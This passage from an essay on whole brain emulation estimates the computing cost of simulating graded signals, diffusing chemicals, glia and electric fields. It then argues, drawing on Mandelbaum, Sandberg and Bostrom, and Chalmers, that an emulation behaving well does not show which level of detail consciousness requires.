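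Some graded signals hardly affect this calculation. When a raised voltage in one cell strengthens the effect of its spikes, as it did in slices of ferret cortex, the computer only has to look up the recent voltage when a spike arrives. But some synapses, like those of a photoreceptor, release transmitter continuously, so there are no spikes to trigger updates. If every synapse in a human brain worked like that, the computer would have to update all of them all the time, raising the number of synaptic updates back to 10^18 or 10^19 per second. Graded signalling can therefore greatly increase the computation a digital simulation needs without making the simulation impossible.

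### Slow chemicals and fast fields

A simulation can update the concentrations of diffusing chemicals less often if those concentrations change slowly and the receptors that detect them respond slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which neurons up to 20 micrometres away could detect a single release of dopamine, which had a half-life of 100 milliseconds. A concentration with that half-life falls by only 0.07% in a tenth of a millisecond, so updating it 10,000 times a second would be unnecessary. It falls by about 7% in 10 milliseconds, so 100 updates per second are enough to follow it.

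The spacing matters as well as the timing. A simple program divides the brain into boxes and moves some of the chemical from each box to its six neighbours at every step. If the step is too long, a box would have to give away more than it contains, and the calculation breaks down. The longest workable step is

h² / (6D),

where h is the width of a box and D measures how fast the chemical spreads. For a small molecule in brain tissue, D is about 0.3 square micrometres per millisecond. With boxes 10 micrometres wide, the limit is about 55 milliseconds, so a step of 10 milliseconds is safe.

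A human brain contains about 1.4 × 10^12 boxes of that size. Updating them 100 times a second for 200 different chemicals takes about 3 × 10^16 updates per second, far fewer than constantly updating the synapses would take. But if differences over a single micrometre matter, the simulation needs a thousand times as many boxes, and the longest time step it can use is a hundred times shorter. One chemical would then take at least 2.5 × 10^18 updates per second. Inside a synapse, where the distances are smallest, a modeller can avoid most of this computation by using the measured response of the receiving cell instead of simulating the transmitter's movement across the gap.

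Glia and genes also tend to work slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating glia in as much detail as neurons would increase memory requirements at least tenfold but processing requirements by much less, because calcium signals in glia take seconds. Gene activity changes over minutes or hours.

Unlike chemical concentrations, electric fields must be updated at every time step, because they change as soon as the currents do. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that fields would add roughly 10 terabytes of memory, using boxes of the same size. At 10,000 steps per second, the simulation would need about 1.4 × 10^16 field updates per second. Each takes more arithmetic than an update for a chemical, because the field at one point depends on currents all around it. This is a lot of computation, but not prohibitive compared with the rest of the simulation.

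It is much harder to find out what the chemicals do. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's hundreds of signalling molecules. Modellers therefore often don't know which cells release a peptide, when they release it or how strongly it acts, and a faster computer wouldn't help them find out.

### Mandelbaum's doubts

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum traces optimism about whole brain emulation to two sources. Computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computation, makes emulation look possible in principle, and the success of projects that map the brain's connections makes it look possible in practice. Mandelbaum argues that this optimism may be misplaced and that emulation is no more promising than other speculative routes to superhuman artificial intelligence. He also doubts that it offers a way to live forever.

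You could accept computationalism and have a perfect wiring diagram of a brain and still not know what to program. Computationalism implies that some computation is enough for a mind, but it doesn't specify which one or at what level of the brain to look for it. A wiring diagram shows what connects to what, but the same wiring can support very different activity, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks illustrate.

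Sandberg and Bostrom argue that one can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence or consciousness, as long as one has a complete list of its parts and knows the local rules by which they change. But they admit that deciding which data are relevant takes some understanding of what the parts do.

Most neuroscientists think that long-term memories depend mainly on the strengths and arrangement of synapses. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel has argued that neurons may instead store some information in molecules inside the cell. If he is right, a scan that recorded every synapse could miss a person's memories, and an emulation might have to include proteins or even smaller details. By the 2008 estimates, simulating the brain down to its proteome takes 100 million times as much computing power as simulating it as a spiking network.

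Researchers could settle this question by training an animal, scanning its brain, building emulations with and without the molecular details, and testing which ones retain what the animal learned. Nobody can do this yet.

### Why good behaviour doesn't settle the grain of experience

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar way to find out which details matter in general. They suggest collecting as much data as possible about small animals such as worms, fish and flies, and then determining by experiment which details a faithful emulation needs. They call the question of which variables are essential "strictly empirical". That is right if "essential" means essential for brain activity, behaviour or memory, but their report deliberately leaves consciousness aside.

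Suppose engineers build four emulations of you, one each at the level of the spiking network, electrophysiology, the metabolome and the proteome. The spiking-network emulation gets confused and forgets your friends' names, but the other three talk and act as you might. We could conclude that your behaviour depends on graded voltages but not on the finer chemistry.

One hypothesis is that an emulation has your experiences if it includes enough detail to behave as you do. Another is that it must also include your proteins. Both predict that all three successful emulations will say that they enjoy the taste of coffee. The emulation without proteins will say so whether or not it tastes anything, because it reproduces the voltages and connections that make you say so. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

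Testing what happens inside the emulations would rule out a machine that looked up its answers in an enormous table, but it wouldn't settle whether the emulations have experiences. Whatever level of internal detail an emulation matched, someone could propose that experience depends on the next level down, and the emulation would behave the same whether or not that was true.

Bad behaviour is also an uncertain guide to whether an emulation is conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form lasting memories. It would fail most tests of behaviour and memory. But people with severe amnesia have experiences, so failing these tests wouldn't show that the emulation, or the spiking network that forgot your friends' names, had none.

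We need a further principle to draw conclusions about experience from behaviour. Chalmers argues for the principle that experience stays the same if a system keeps the organization that determines how it is disposed to behave. If he is right, we can also use experiments on behaviour to find out how much detail experience requires. Godfrey-Smith thinks that finer differences can affect experience too, and an emulation that behaved perfectly wouldn't prove him wrong.

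Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. It might well persuade people, since it would be hard to talk every day to someone who seemed to be an old friend and still doubt that they felt anything. But more of the same behaviour doesn't address the doubt about what the emulation feels. Cautious engineers could keep adding detail, raising the computation required from 10^22 operations per second to 10^25 and then 10^26, but without a theory of experience they wouldn't know when to stop.
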